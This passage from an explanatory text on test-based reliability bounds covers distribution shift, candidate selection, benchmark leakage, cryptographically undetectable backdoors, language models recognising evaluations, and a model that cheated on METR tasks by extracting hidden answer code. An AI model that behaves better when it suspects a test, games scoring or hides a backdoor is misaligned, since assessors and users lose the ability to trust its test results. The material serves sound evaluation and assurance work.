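The other standard bound uses a ratio. For each kind of episode, divide its frequency in use by its frequency in the tests, and let *w* be the largest result. No kind of violation is then more than *w* times as common in use as in the tests, so

*q* ≤ *wp*.

Suppose it rains in 2 per cent of the braking tests but in 20 per cent of episodes in use. Suppose also that the rainy tests resemble rainy driving in every other respect, and the dry tests resemble dry driving. The two distributions differ most on the set of all rainy episodes, so *D* is 18 per cent. Rain is ten times as common in use as in the tests and dry weather is slightly less common, so *w* is 10. (Rain also breaks the braking proof's assumption of a dry road, but the network's contract does not depend on the road surface.)

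If *p* is at most 0.1 per cent, the distance bound on *q* is 18.1 per cent and the ratio bound is 1 per cent. The distance bound is useless here because it allows for a network that fails in all the extra rain. The ratio bound takes into account that such a network would have failed the rainy tests too.

The ratio bound can't be improved without more information. A network that never fails in dry weather but fails in 5 per cent of rainy episodes has a violation rate of 0.1 per cent in the tests and 1 per cent in use. The tests don't rule this network out, because only 60 of the 3,000 passes were in rain, and 60 passes bound the violation rate in rain at only about 5 per cent.

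### How many tests each condition needs

The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Suppose condition *i* makes up a share *uᵢ* of use, and the network has passed all *nᵢ* tests in it. If the network's violation rates imply more than 3 expected failures in total, it had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. Among the networks this does not exclude, the violation rate in use is highest when all 3 expected failures fall in the condition with the largest share of use per test, *uᵢ*/*nᵢ*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate in use is therefore 3 times that largest ratio.

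For rain, this gives 3 × 0.2/60, or 1 per cent, as before. Another 540 rainy passes would bring the bound back to 0.1 per cent. With their old mix of weather, the testers would need 27,000 more episodes to reach that bound.

A violation in one of the 60 rainy tests also adds more to the estimated violation rate in use (0.33 percentage points) than a violation in one of the 2,940 dry tests (0.03 percentage points).

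If nobody knows how often it will rain when the component is in use, the testers can still bound the violation rate by assuming the worst mix of weather. With 1,500 passes in each kind of weather, the rate is at most 0.2 per cent in either, and so at most 0.2 per cent for any mix of the two. This is only twice the bound they could have had if they had known the mix.

### A condition that the tests leave out

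Now suppose that fog makes up 1 per cent of use and none of the tests, and that the tests otherwise match use. The ratio of use frequency to test frequency is infinite for fog, so the ratio bound gives no limit. *D* is 1 per cent, so the distance bound still limits the violation rate in use to 1.1 per cent.

More passes without fog barely lower the bound. It is still just over 1 per cent after a million of them, because the network might fail in every foggy episode without changing the test results. If the tests have too little rain and no fog, the engineer can use the ratio bound for the conditions in the tests and add fog's full share, which gives about 2 per cent.

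Thirty foggy passes would restore the bound of 0.1 per cent, since 3 × 0.01/30 is 0.1 per cent. But they would bound the failure rate in fog itself only at about 10 per cent. For someone who lives in a valley where 30 per cent of braking episodes happen in fog, the overall bound would be 3 per cent. An assessor has to decide whose driving the use distribution describes, because an average over all drivers can hide a high risk to a few.

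The engineer could instead add "no fog" to the contract's assumptions, but the proof would then no longer cover the car in fog, and something else would have to keep it safe there.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Testers often collect whatever data is easiest to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. A test team might drive near its office, during working hours, in clean cars. The 60 rainy episodes might then all come from light drizzle on roads the team knows well. Suppose heavy rain makes up 5 per cent of use but only 3 of the 3,000 tests. The ratio for heavy rain is then 50, which raises the bound from 1 to 5 per cent. Splitting a condition into finer ones can only raise the largest ratio or leave it unchanged, so low ratios for broad categories are weak evidence that the tests match use.

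Testers also can't correct for a condition they did not record. If nobody noted whether the windscreen was dirty or the sun was low, there are no frequencies to compare. Testers may not even see the difference in the test record, because episodes with a dirty windscreen have the same label as the rest.

If a program can tell simulated images from real ones perfectly, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 100 per cent and the ratio is infinite. Both bounds are then useless, even if the images differ only in ways that don't affect the network, because the bounds count every difference. To rely on tests in simulation, an engineer has to argue separately that the differences don't change the network's errors.

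In a closed loop, the component itself can cause the mismatch. Suppose the testers record images while a human driver brakes smoothly, then run the network on the recordings. In use, the network's distance estimates control the brakes. An overestimate of 1.9 metres satisfies the contract, but it delays braking, so the next images come from a closer and faster approach than any in the recordings. The network may be less accurate on those images, and a larger error would take the car even further from the recorded conditions.

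Errors can build up quickly this way. Suppose the network misreports 1 in 1,000 of the recorded images, which would average 0.08 misreports in an episode of 80 reports. Suppose also that the first misreport puts the car in a situation unlike any recording. The tests don't measure the error rate after that, so every later report could be wrong. The average could then be as high as 3.2 misreports per episode, 40 times the average estimated from the recordings.

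Feedback can also help, as it may have done in the landing study by Li and colleagues, where the controller kept the aircraft near its intended path. The 3,000 braking episodes include the effect of feedback only if the network controlled the brakes during the tests. They also describe only the controller that was in the car at the time. If an engineer later makes the controller brake earlier, the camera will record a different set of approaches.

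### Repeated tests and retrained networks

Even a deliberate attempt to reproduce a test distribution can fail. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original.

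Much of the fall depended on how the researchers chose the photographs. They had asked paid workers which photographs matched each label. When they kept only those the workers chose most consistently, the classifiers scored slightly higher than on the original set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the fall to random noise in the workers' choices, which had made the new photographs harder than intended. They estimated that 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Even a 3.6-point shift would be 36 times the braking network's claimed violation rate of 0.1 per cent.

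Networks with almost the same test results can also respond differently when the inputs shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same kind of network several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary tests but differed much more on some stress tests, such as distorted photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers called this underspecification, because the training data and the ordinary tests don't determine which of these networks training will produce.

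Later work found more regularity than this might suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many classifiers on ordinary and shifted data. Classifiers that did better on ordinary data usually did better on shifted data too, although the relationship was weak for some shifts, including one between hospitals. Ordinary test results can therefore help an engineer choose between networks, but they don't establish how often the chosen network will fail after a shift. And if one braking network passes 30 tests in fog, that is poor evidence about how a retrained copy will perform.

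### TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions

A researcher who has recorded the conditions can measure the errors under each condition separately. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, the Boeing camera network in Păsăreanu and colleagues' taxiing example. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the right band for 91.25 per cent of the bright images, but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones.

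They published part of the error tables, which cover 15 combinations of position and heading. The table below gives the share of correct answers for four of these combinations, counting only images for which TaxiNet's answer was also one of the four.

| True position and heading | Correct, bright | Correct, dark |
|---|---|---|
| Central, straight ahead | 91% | 44% |
| Central, turned to one side | 97% | 99% |
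| Central, turned to the other side | 98% | 28% |
| Left of centre, straight ahead | 85% | 11% |

The 99 per cent in the dark column is misleading. In the dark, TaxiNet often classified the aircraft as "central, turned to one side" when it was pointing straight ahead. It did so for 54 per cent of the dark images in the first row and 70 per cent of those in the last, so its high score in the second row may partly reflect a bias towards that class. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this pattern of errors, which would make a controller keep correcting a turn that the aircraft had not made.

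Watson and colleagues then calculated how these errors would affect the aircraft. They define a scenario as 20 time steps in one kind of light.

1. For each true position and heading, the error table gives the probability of each possible estimate.
2. The controller's command follows from the estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next position and heading. Together these give the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.
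3. Applying those probabilities 20 times gives the chance that the aircraft goes more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees from it, and the likely states of an aircraft that does neither.
4. Those states are the starting point for the next scenario, which can have different light.

The next table gives the highest probability of such a failure, with one column for an aircraft that starts central and straight with probability at least 0.9 and another for one that starts on the far right with probability at least 0.9. "Pooled" means the calculation used a single error table for all the images.

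| Light | Starts central and straight | Starts far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled figure for a central start is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light. For one that taxis only in the dark, it is little more than half the right figure. Pooling assumes that the light changes at random from one step to the next, in the proportions of Boeing's data set, but a real aircraft may spend the whole journey in the dark.

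In bright light, starting on the far right raises the probability of failure from 3.0 to 21.5 per cent. The network's own mistakes can take the aircraft there, so tests that always began on the centre line and lasted only a few steps would miss much of the danger.

An airport operator may not know in what order bright and dark stretches will come. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. Suppose there is a condition on the aircraft's likely starting states with two properties. If it holds before a scenario, bright or dark, the scenario ends in failure with probability at most *ε*. If the aircraft does not fail, the condition holds again afterwards. Then *k* scenarios in any order end in failure with probability at most

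1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

For bright scenarios alone, they found such a condition with *ε* = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten in a row is below 10 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they used *ε* = 0.306, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability of 52 per cent after two scenarios and 84 per cent after five. The rule doesn't require knowing how often each kind of light occurs, because it allows for the worst order. For a network that performs as poorly in the dark as TaxiNet, the bound is too weak to justify using the network there.

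They tried the same method on a simulated racing car that steers by laser measurements. From a good starting position, four left turns in a row had a failure probability of up to 33.8 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for four right turns. A designer could therefore allow the car only on clockwise tracks, or improve it on left turns first.

Watson and colleagues warn readers not to take the exact probabilities too seriously. Their calculation treats the measured error frequencies as the true ones. Models that use intervals instead of single probabilities can address this problem. The calculation also assumes that each estimate is independent of earlier ones, given the light and the aircraft's state. But a skid mark that causes a TaxiNet error at one step would probably cause another at the next, and several wrong commands in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread over a long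 journey.

The method also assumes that each set of images represents its condition. In her 2023 slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu considers what to do if TaxiNet's 11,108 images are not representative. One of her answers is that the system should at least be safe in the average case that the data describe. This is a sensible minimum, since an aircraft that fails on its own test data is not ready for use, but success on that data is no evidence about conditions it leaves out. Her other approach, the weakest assumption described earlier, does not use frequencies, so it holds under any shift in the distribution, but someone must then show that the network satisfies it.

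### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply a similar idea to data that a component collects in operation. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain at night", and counts successes and failures separately for each. It then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall figure.

The estimate for a situation with *r* successes and *s* failures is

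(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2),

which is the chance of another success under the uniform prior used earlier for runs of passes. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which is 1 when there are no data and falls towards zero as they accumulate.

They tested it on a network that finds objects in driving images, and counted how many of the people in 10,000 images the network detected.

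| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure is a good guide to performance on clear days but not in fog. The estimate for fog is based on only 22 people, but this is enough to suggest a real difference. If the 22 detections were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 8 to 45 per cent, well below 65. They may not have been, because several of the people could have been in the same image. Herd and colleagues propose either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data in them first.

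Weighting the separate estimates by how often each situation appears in the images gives an overall rate of 65 per cent, the same as pooling, because the weights and the counts come from the same images. The separate estimates are useful when the situations occur at different frequencies in use, because an engineer can then change the weights without repeating the tests.

This depends on identifying the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns and found that the foggy estimate rose. They conclude that moderate mislabelling does not change which situations look riskiest. But their formula implies that estimates for rare situations are very sensitive to mislabelling. If a program mislabelled 1 per cent of the clear-day results as foggy, it would add about 28 detections and 15 misses to the foggy count. The foggy estimate would rise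 from 25 to 51 per cent and its stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would also look more reliable.

A list of situations soon grows too long to test. Ten features of the surroundings with three values each give 59,049 combinations, almost 20 times the number of braking episodes. Most combinations would have no data, and for those the formula would give 50 per cent, which comes entirely from the prior. Failures can also cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. Herd and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the overall figure does not cover situations that nobody thought to list.

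### What unlabelled data from use can show

Images collected during use are often plentiful, but few come with a true distance measured by laser or a label from a person. Learning theorists have studied when such unlabelled images can show that earlier test results still apply. Most of this work concerns components that answer yes or no. For the braking car, the question might be whether the car ahead is within 28 metres, the distance at which the controller brakes from top speed.

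Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound for such components, which compares the network with a chosen class of simpler classifiers:

error in use ≤ error in the tests + discrepancy + *λ*.

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from test images to use images, in how often the network disagrees with any one classifier in the class. *λ* is the smallest sum of test error and error in use that any one classifier in the class could achieve.

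The bound follows from comparing the network with the classifier that achieves *λ*. If the network is wrong on an image in use, either that classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. The discrepancy limits how much more often they disagree in use than in the tests. In the tests, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound.

The discrepancy depends only on differences between images that affect the classifiers' answers, so it can be small even when the total variation distance is 100 per cent. If simulated images differ from real ones only in a faint texture, and neither the network nor any classifier in the class responds to that texture, the discrepancy is zero. An engineer can estimate the discrepancy without labels, because it depends only on whether two classifiers agree. But *λ* depends on the correct answers for the images met in use,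 and unlabelled images don't include those answers.

Suppose the cars in a new market are a tenth smaller than those in the tests, and also a tenth closer to the camera. The images could look almost the same as before. A network that estimates distance from apparent size would report 30 metres when the true distance was 27, breaking its contract, and comparing the new images with the test images would not reveal the change.

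Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that an algorithm without labels from use cannot detect whether the correct answers have changed since the tests. They compare two worlds with identical images. In the ordinary world the correct answers stay the same, and in the other every correct answer in use is the opposite of what it was in the tests. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way. If it approves a good classifier in the ordinary world, it also approves that classifier in the reversed one, where the classifier is nearly always wrong.

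They therefore ask for a more limited guarantee. The algorithm receives labelled examples from the tests and unlabelled ones from use, then either supplies a classifier or rejects the data. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

- If it supplies a classifier, the classifier's error in use is small, apart from an unavoidable term that depends on *λ*.
- If the inputs in use have exactly the same distribution as those in the tests, it does not reject.

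The guarantee holds however the inputs in use are distributed. But the algorithm may reject any shift, even a harmless one, so a rejection is not evidence that the network fails in use.

One such algorithm computes the average of each input, of each product of two inputs, and so on up to products of some chosen size, and rejects if any average differs much between the tests and use. This works for classifiers that always lie between two simple polynomials. The average gap between the polynomials depends only on averages of products of the inputs, so if the gap is small in the tests and those averages match, it must be small in use too.

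Stavropoulos describes a related procedure for testing a classifier that is already trained, which is closer to an assessor's problem. The procedure multiplies the classifier's answers by products of the inputs, then compares the averages from the tests with the averages from use. If they match closely enough, the discrepancy is small. The procedure needs no labels and no access to the inside of the network.

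The main obstacle is the amount of computation and data required. The braking camera's images have 1.8 million inputs, which gives about 1.6 trillion products of two inputs to average, and the theory usually requires products of more than two. Klivans and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of classifier, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. One such class is the functions of yes-or-no inputs whose answer never changes from yes to no when an input changes from no to yes. For *d* inputs, the required number is 2 to the power of 0.04*d*, once *d* is large enough. With 1,000 inputs, the formula gives about a trillion examples.

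Even simple classifiers can take a long time to check to high accuracy. For classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, Stavropoulos proves that, under his version of the guarantee, a broad family of algorithms needs time that grows at least as fast as *d* raised to a power proportional to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted excess error. For an excess error of 1 in 1,000, 1/*ε* is 1,000. The proof covers only certain combinations of *d* and *ε*, but it gives little hope that a general method could confirm the braking network's claim in this way.

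*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a more encouraging result, an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units. The algorithm makes no assumption about the use distribution, but it requires the training data to be bounded and to have few extreme values. TaxiNet has 24 layers, so this result doesn't apply to it or to similar camera networks.

An algorithm can also abstain on individual inputs rather than reject everything. The learner supplies a classifier and a set of inputs on which to trust it. The classifier should make few errors within that set when in use, and the set should leave out few of the inputs seen in the tests. A braking network of this kind might give no answer in fog but work as usual in sunshine. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that the share of inputs its method refuses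 is at most a multiple of the total variation distance, so a small shift leads to few refusals. The car would still need a safe way to act when the network gave no answer.

The braking project can use unlabelled data more simply, to estimate how often each condition occurs. A person can see whether it is raining in a recording without knowing the distance to the car ahead. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen episodes from existing cars are rainy, the share of rain in use is probably between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent. That estimate is accurate enough to show that a test record with 2 per cent rain has too little, and to calculate the ratio needed to correct it.

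The same recordings can put an upper limit on the share of driving that the tests leave out. If reviewers examine 3,000 random episodes from use and find none in a condition missing from the tests, the rule for runs of passes gives 95 per cent confidence that such episodes make up at most 0.1 per cent of use. Even if the network failed in all of them, they would add at most 0.1 percentage points to its violation rate. If the tests support a limit of 0.1 per cent in the conditions they cover, the total is at most 0.2 per cent. Confidence in the total falls to 90 per cent because either limit could be wrong. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a missing condition, and they would probably not notice that the cars in a new market were a tenth smaller.

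## Components fitted to the tests or able to recognise them

Tests drawn from exactly the right distribution can still mislead. The braking network's bound of 0.1 per cent assumes that the testers chose one network before they drew the episodes, and that the network behaves in a test as it would in the same situation on the road. Either assumption can fail when a developer tests many versions, buys a network from someone else, or tests a model that can recognise a test.

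### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose a team trains 100 braking networks, runs each through 3,000 episodes and submits one that passes them all. Every network has a violation rate just above 0.1 per cent, so none meets the specification of "at most 1 in 1,000". Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing every episode. If their results are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the team has about a 99 per cent chance of finding a network to submit. Its test record will look the same as that of a team that trained only one.

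To correct for this, the team needs a bound *p* high enough that networks with rates above *p* have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing even one clean record between them. Each such network passes *n* tests with probability below (1 − *p*)ⁿ. There are at most 100 of them, so the chance that at least one passes is below 100(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.0005.

For 100 candidates, *pn* is about ln 2,000, or 7.6, so the bound on *p* after 3,000 passes is about 0.25 per cent. For *m* candidates, 7.6 becomes ln(20*m*), which grows slowly as *m* increases.

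| Candidates tested | 95% bound after 3,000 passes | Passes needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.18% | 5,300 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 9,900 |

The correction is valid even if the candidates are run on the same tests and tend to fail the same ones, although it is then stricter than necessary. It usually takes less testing to choose a network with the first 3,000 episodes and then run only that network through 3,000 new ones. The new episodes give a bound of 0.1 per cent with no correction, because the network was chosen before they were drawn.

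An assessor can apply the correction only if the developer discloses how many candidates it tested, including the ones it discarded. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had privately tested several versions of their language models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. With 27 candidate braking networks, the corrected bound would be 0.21 per cent.

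### Reusing one set of tests

A team may also revise a network after it fails and run the same tests again, for example in a simulator. How much this weakens the bound depends on what the team learns from each run.

If the team learns only that the network failed, ten rounds produce ten candidates, and the correction for ten applies. If it learns the number of violations, each round has 3,001 possible answers, and each answer could lead to a different next network. After ten rounds, the team could have built any of up to 3,001¹⁰ networks, and the same calculation gives a bound of 2.7 per cent. If the team learns which episodes failed, a single round has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible answers and the bound is about 50 per cent. These are worst cases, but the last can happen if an engineer adds the failed episodes to the training data and the network memorises them.

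Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used this kind of counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* and showed the danger in an experiment. They generated 10,000 random data points for training and another 10,000 for testing, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets, and it was right on over 63 per cent of the test set.

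The reusable holdout puts a program between the analyst and the test set, so that the analyst learns too little about the test set to fit a classifier to it. When the analyst asks how accurate a classifier is, the program compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, the program only confirms the training figure. If they differ, it gives the test figure with random noise added. The program can answer a very large number of questions, but only a limited number of its answers can reveal a difference between the two figures. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposed an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

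The reusable holdout would not help the braking project much. In the experiment, its answers could be off by 4 percentage points, which is 40 times the violation rate the project wants to claim. The test set it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 percentage points would take at least about a million episodes, which is much more work than collecting three thousand fresh ones.

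### Tests that appear in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the tests and their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark, or standard test set, of 500 problems from public software projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a fault, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem's text.

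In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not specify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning included details of the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed less contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, which suggests that a test set can have a poor oracle even when it is free of leaks.

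*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leaks of benchmark questions in four base models, language models that haven't gone through the final stages of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the reference answer. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark and 80 per cent of those in a mathematics benchmark in this way. It also reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the problems.

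The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. Marking every leaked question as wrong is probably too harsh, since a model might have solved some of them without having seen them. The recalculation may also miss leaks, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

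For the braking network, the equivalent would be training on images from the same drives as the tests. If 2,900 of the 3,000 episodes came from drives also used in training, only the other 100 would be independent evidence about new drives, and the bound would be 3 per cent.

Testers can look for this problem by changing the tests slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for 89 programming tasks and modified versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the originals and 62.5 per cent of the modified tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 and 68.0 per cent. These drops suggest that the models were fitted to the originals, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Privately written tests avoid the difficulty if nobody publishes them before the model's training ends.

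### Flaws planted by a malicious trainer

A manufacturer that buys a braking network may not be able to trust whoever trained it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant a flaw that no practical amount of testing will find.

The trainer starts with any classifier and produces a second version and a secret key. Someone with the key can alter any input slightly to make the second version give a different answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two versions disagree. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

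The second version therefore passes the same tests as the first, whether the testers pick the inputs at random or search for difficult ones. The statistical bound still holds for randomly drawn inputs, because the altered inputs almost never occur by chance. But the test distribution can no longer be assumed to match use, because a person with the key can choose what the network receives. If that person interferes in 1 per cent of braking episodes, the limit on the violation rate in use rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, as it did when the tests left out fog.

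The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.
- The trainer is malicious and controls the finished model.
- The testers have limited computing power and judge the model by its outputs. Someone who reads the network's code might notice the extra mechanism, even if they could not trigger it.
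- The person with the key can alter the input precisely. Someone who can only change the scene in front of a camera has much less control over the pixels.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, under further cryptographic assumptions. Even a tester who has all the network's parameters and its training data can't detect a planted flaw. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to networks trained in the usual way.

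The theorem means that a test record cannot rule out sabotage, so an assessor needs separate evidence about who trained the network and how. It does not show that an honestly trained network contains a flaw protected by a secret key. Honest training can leave rare failures, like the one behind a mirrored tanker, but testers who search for them may find them because no key protects them.

One partial remedy is for the trainer to prove that the training followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers the trainer did not choose. This works if the customer only needs computing power, but not if the trainer also supplies the expertise. Another is for the customer to add random noise to each input and average the network's answers. This cancels the effect of small alterations to the input, but the customer has to know roughly how large they could be, and too much noise makes the network less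 accurate. Further training by the customer may not remove the flaw.

### Models that can tell tests from use

A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests, even if no trainer was malicious.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of models' ability to distinguish tests from real use, by Needham and colleagues in 2025. Needham's group showed nine leading models a total of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing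 scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with software tools.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer models from each of the three large developers scored higher than older ones.

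These scores imply a minimum for the total variation distance, *D*, between the two sets of transcripts. Suppose a model calls every transcript above some threshold a test. The share of real tests above that threshold can exceed the share of transcripts from use by at most *D*. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, so it is at most

1 − (1 − *D*)²/2.

A score of 0.89 is therefore possible only if *D* is at least 53 per cent. With a distance that large, the distance bound gives almost no information about behaviour in use.

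Some of that distance comes from the choice of transcripts. The tests included many short questions and answers, while the transcripts from use included more programming sessions, so the models may have partly sorted them by subject. The study also measured only what models can do when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

Developers check whether a model mentions being tested, unprompted, in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite two such measurements from 2025. In its tests for scheming, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

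These rates are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can also look for awareness in a network's internal activity. Hugobowne's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs of it in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

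When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. The news site Transformer reported that Astra also mentioned being tested much more often in its reasoning than Sol did. The 0 per cent result is therefore consistent with Astra staying within its limits everywhere, or with it doing so mainly when it suspects a test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

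A simple model shows how much recognition could weaken a bound. Suppose a component recognises a share *r* of its tests and never breaks its specification in those. Only the other tests can reveal a violation, so *n* passes limit its violation rate when it suspects nothing to

3 / [(1 − *r*)*n*].

With 3,000 passes and *r* at 90 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If *r* is 99.9 per cent, the passes set no limit. Nobody can yet measure *r* well enough to correct the limit this way, because neither an AUROC nor the rate of written mentions gives its value.

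Something that appears only in tests can affect a braking network, even though the network has no concept of a test. Suppose the laser rangefinder is visible at the edge of the camera's image, and all the training images with accurate distances came from cars that carried one. The network might be more accurate when the rangefinder is in view. The testers can prevent this by hiding the rangefinder from the camera.

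Making tests indistinguishable from use is much harder for language models. One approach starts from real conversations and replaces the last replies with new ones from the model under test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that even after they replaced nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. Other researchers suppress signs of test awareness in a network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves worse, the ordinary test result was too favourable; otherwise the result is more credible, though the researchers may have suppressed only some of the awareness. This check also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

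### When the scoring rule decides the result

A model can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

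METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

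| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Changing the scoring rule multiplied the estimate by more than 20, while the upper end of the first confidence interval is only 8 times the lower end. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks the model completes, but it is calculated as if the oracle's verdicts were correct. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

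How to score a cheating attempt depends on the claim being tested. If the specification is "completes the task within the rules", the attempt violates it and should count as a failure. But if an assessor wants to know whether a model is too capable to release safely, counting cheating attempts as failures could underestimate its capability, because the model might have been able to complete the tasks honestly.

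Repeating tests without a loophole can help show how much it affected the score. When Anthropic found 11 more unintended solutions in one of Claude Opus 4.6's web-search test results, it blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of them, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent, so cheating had barely affected the result.

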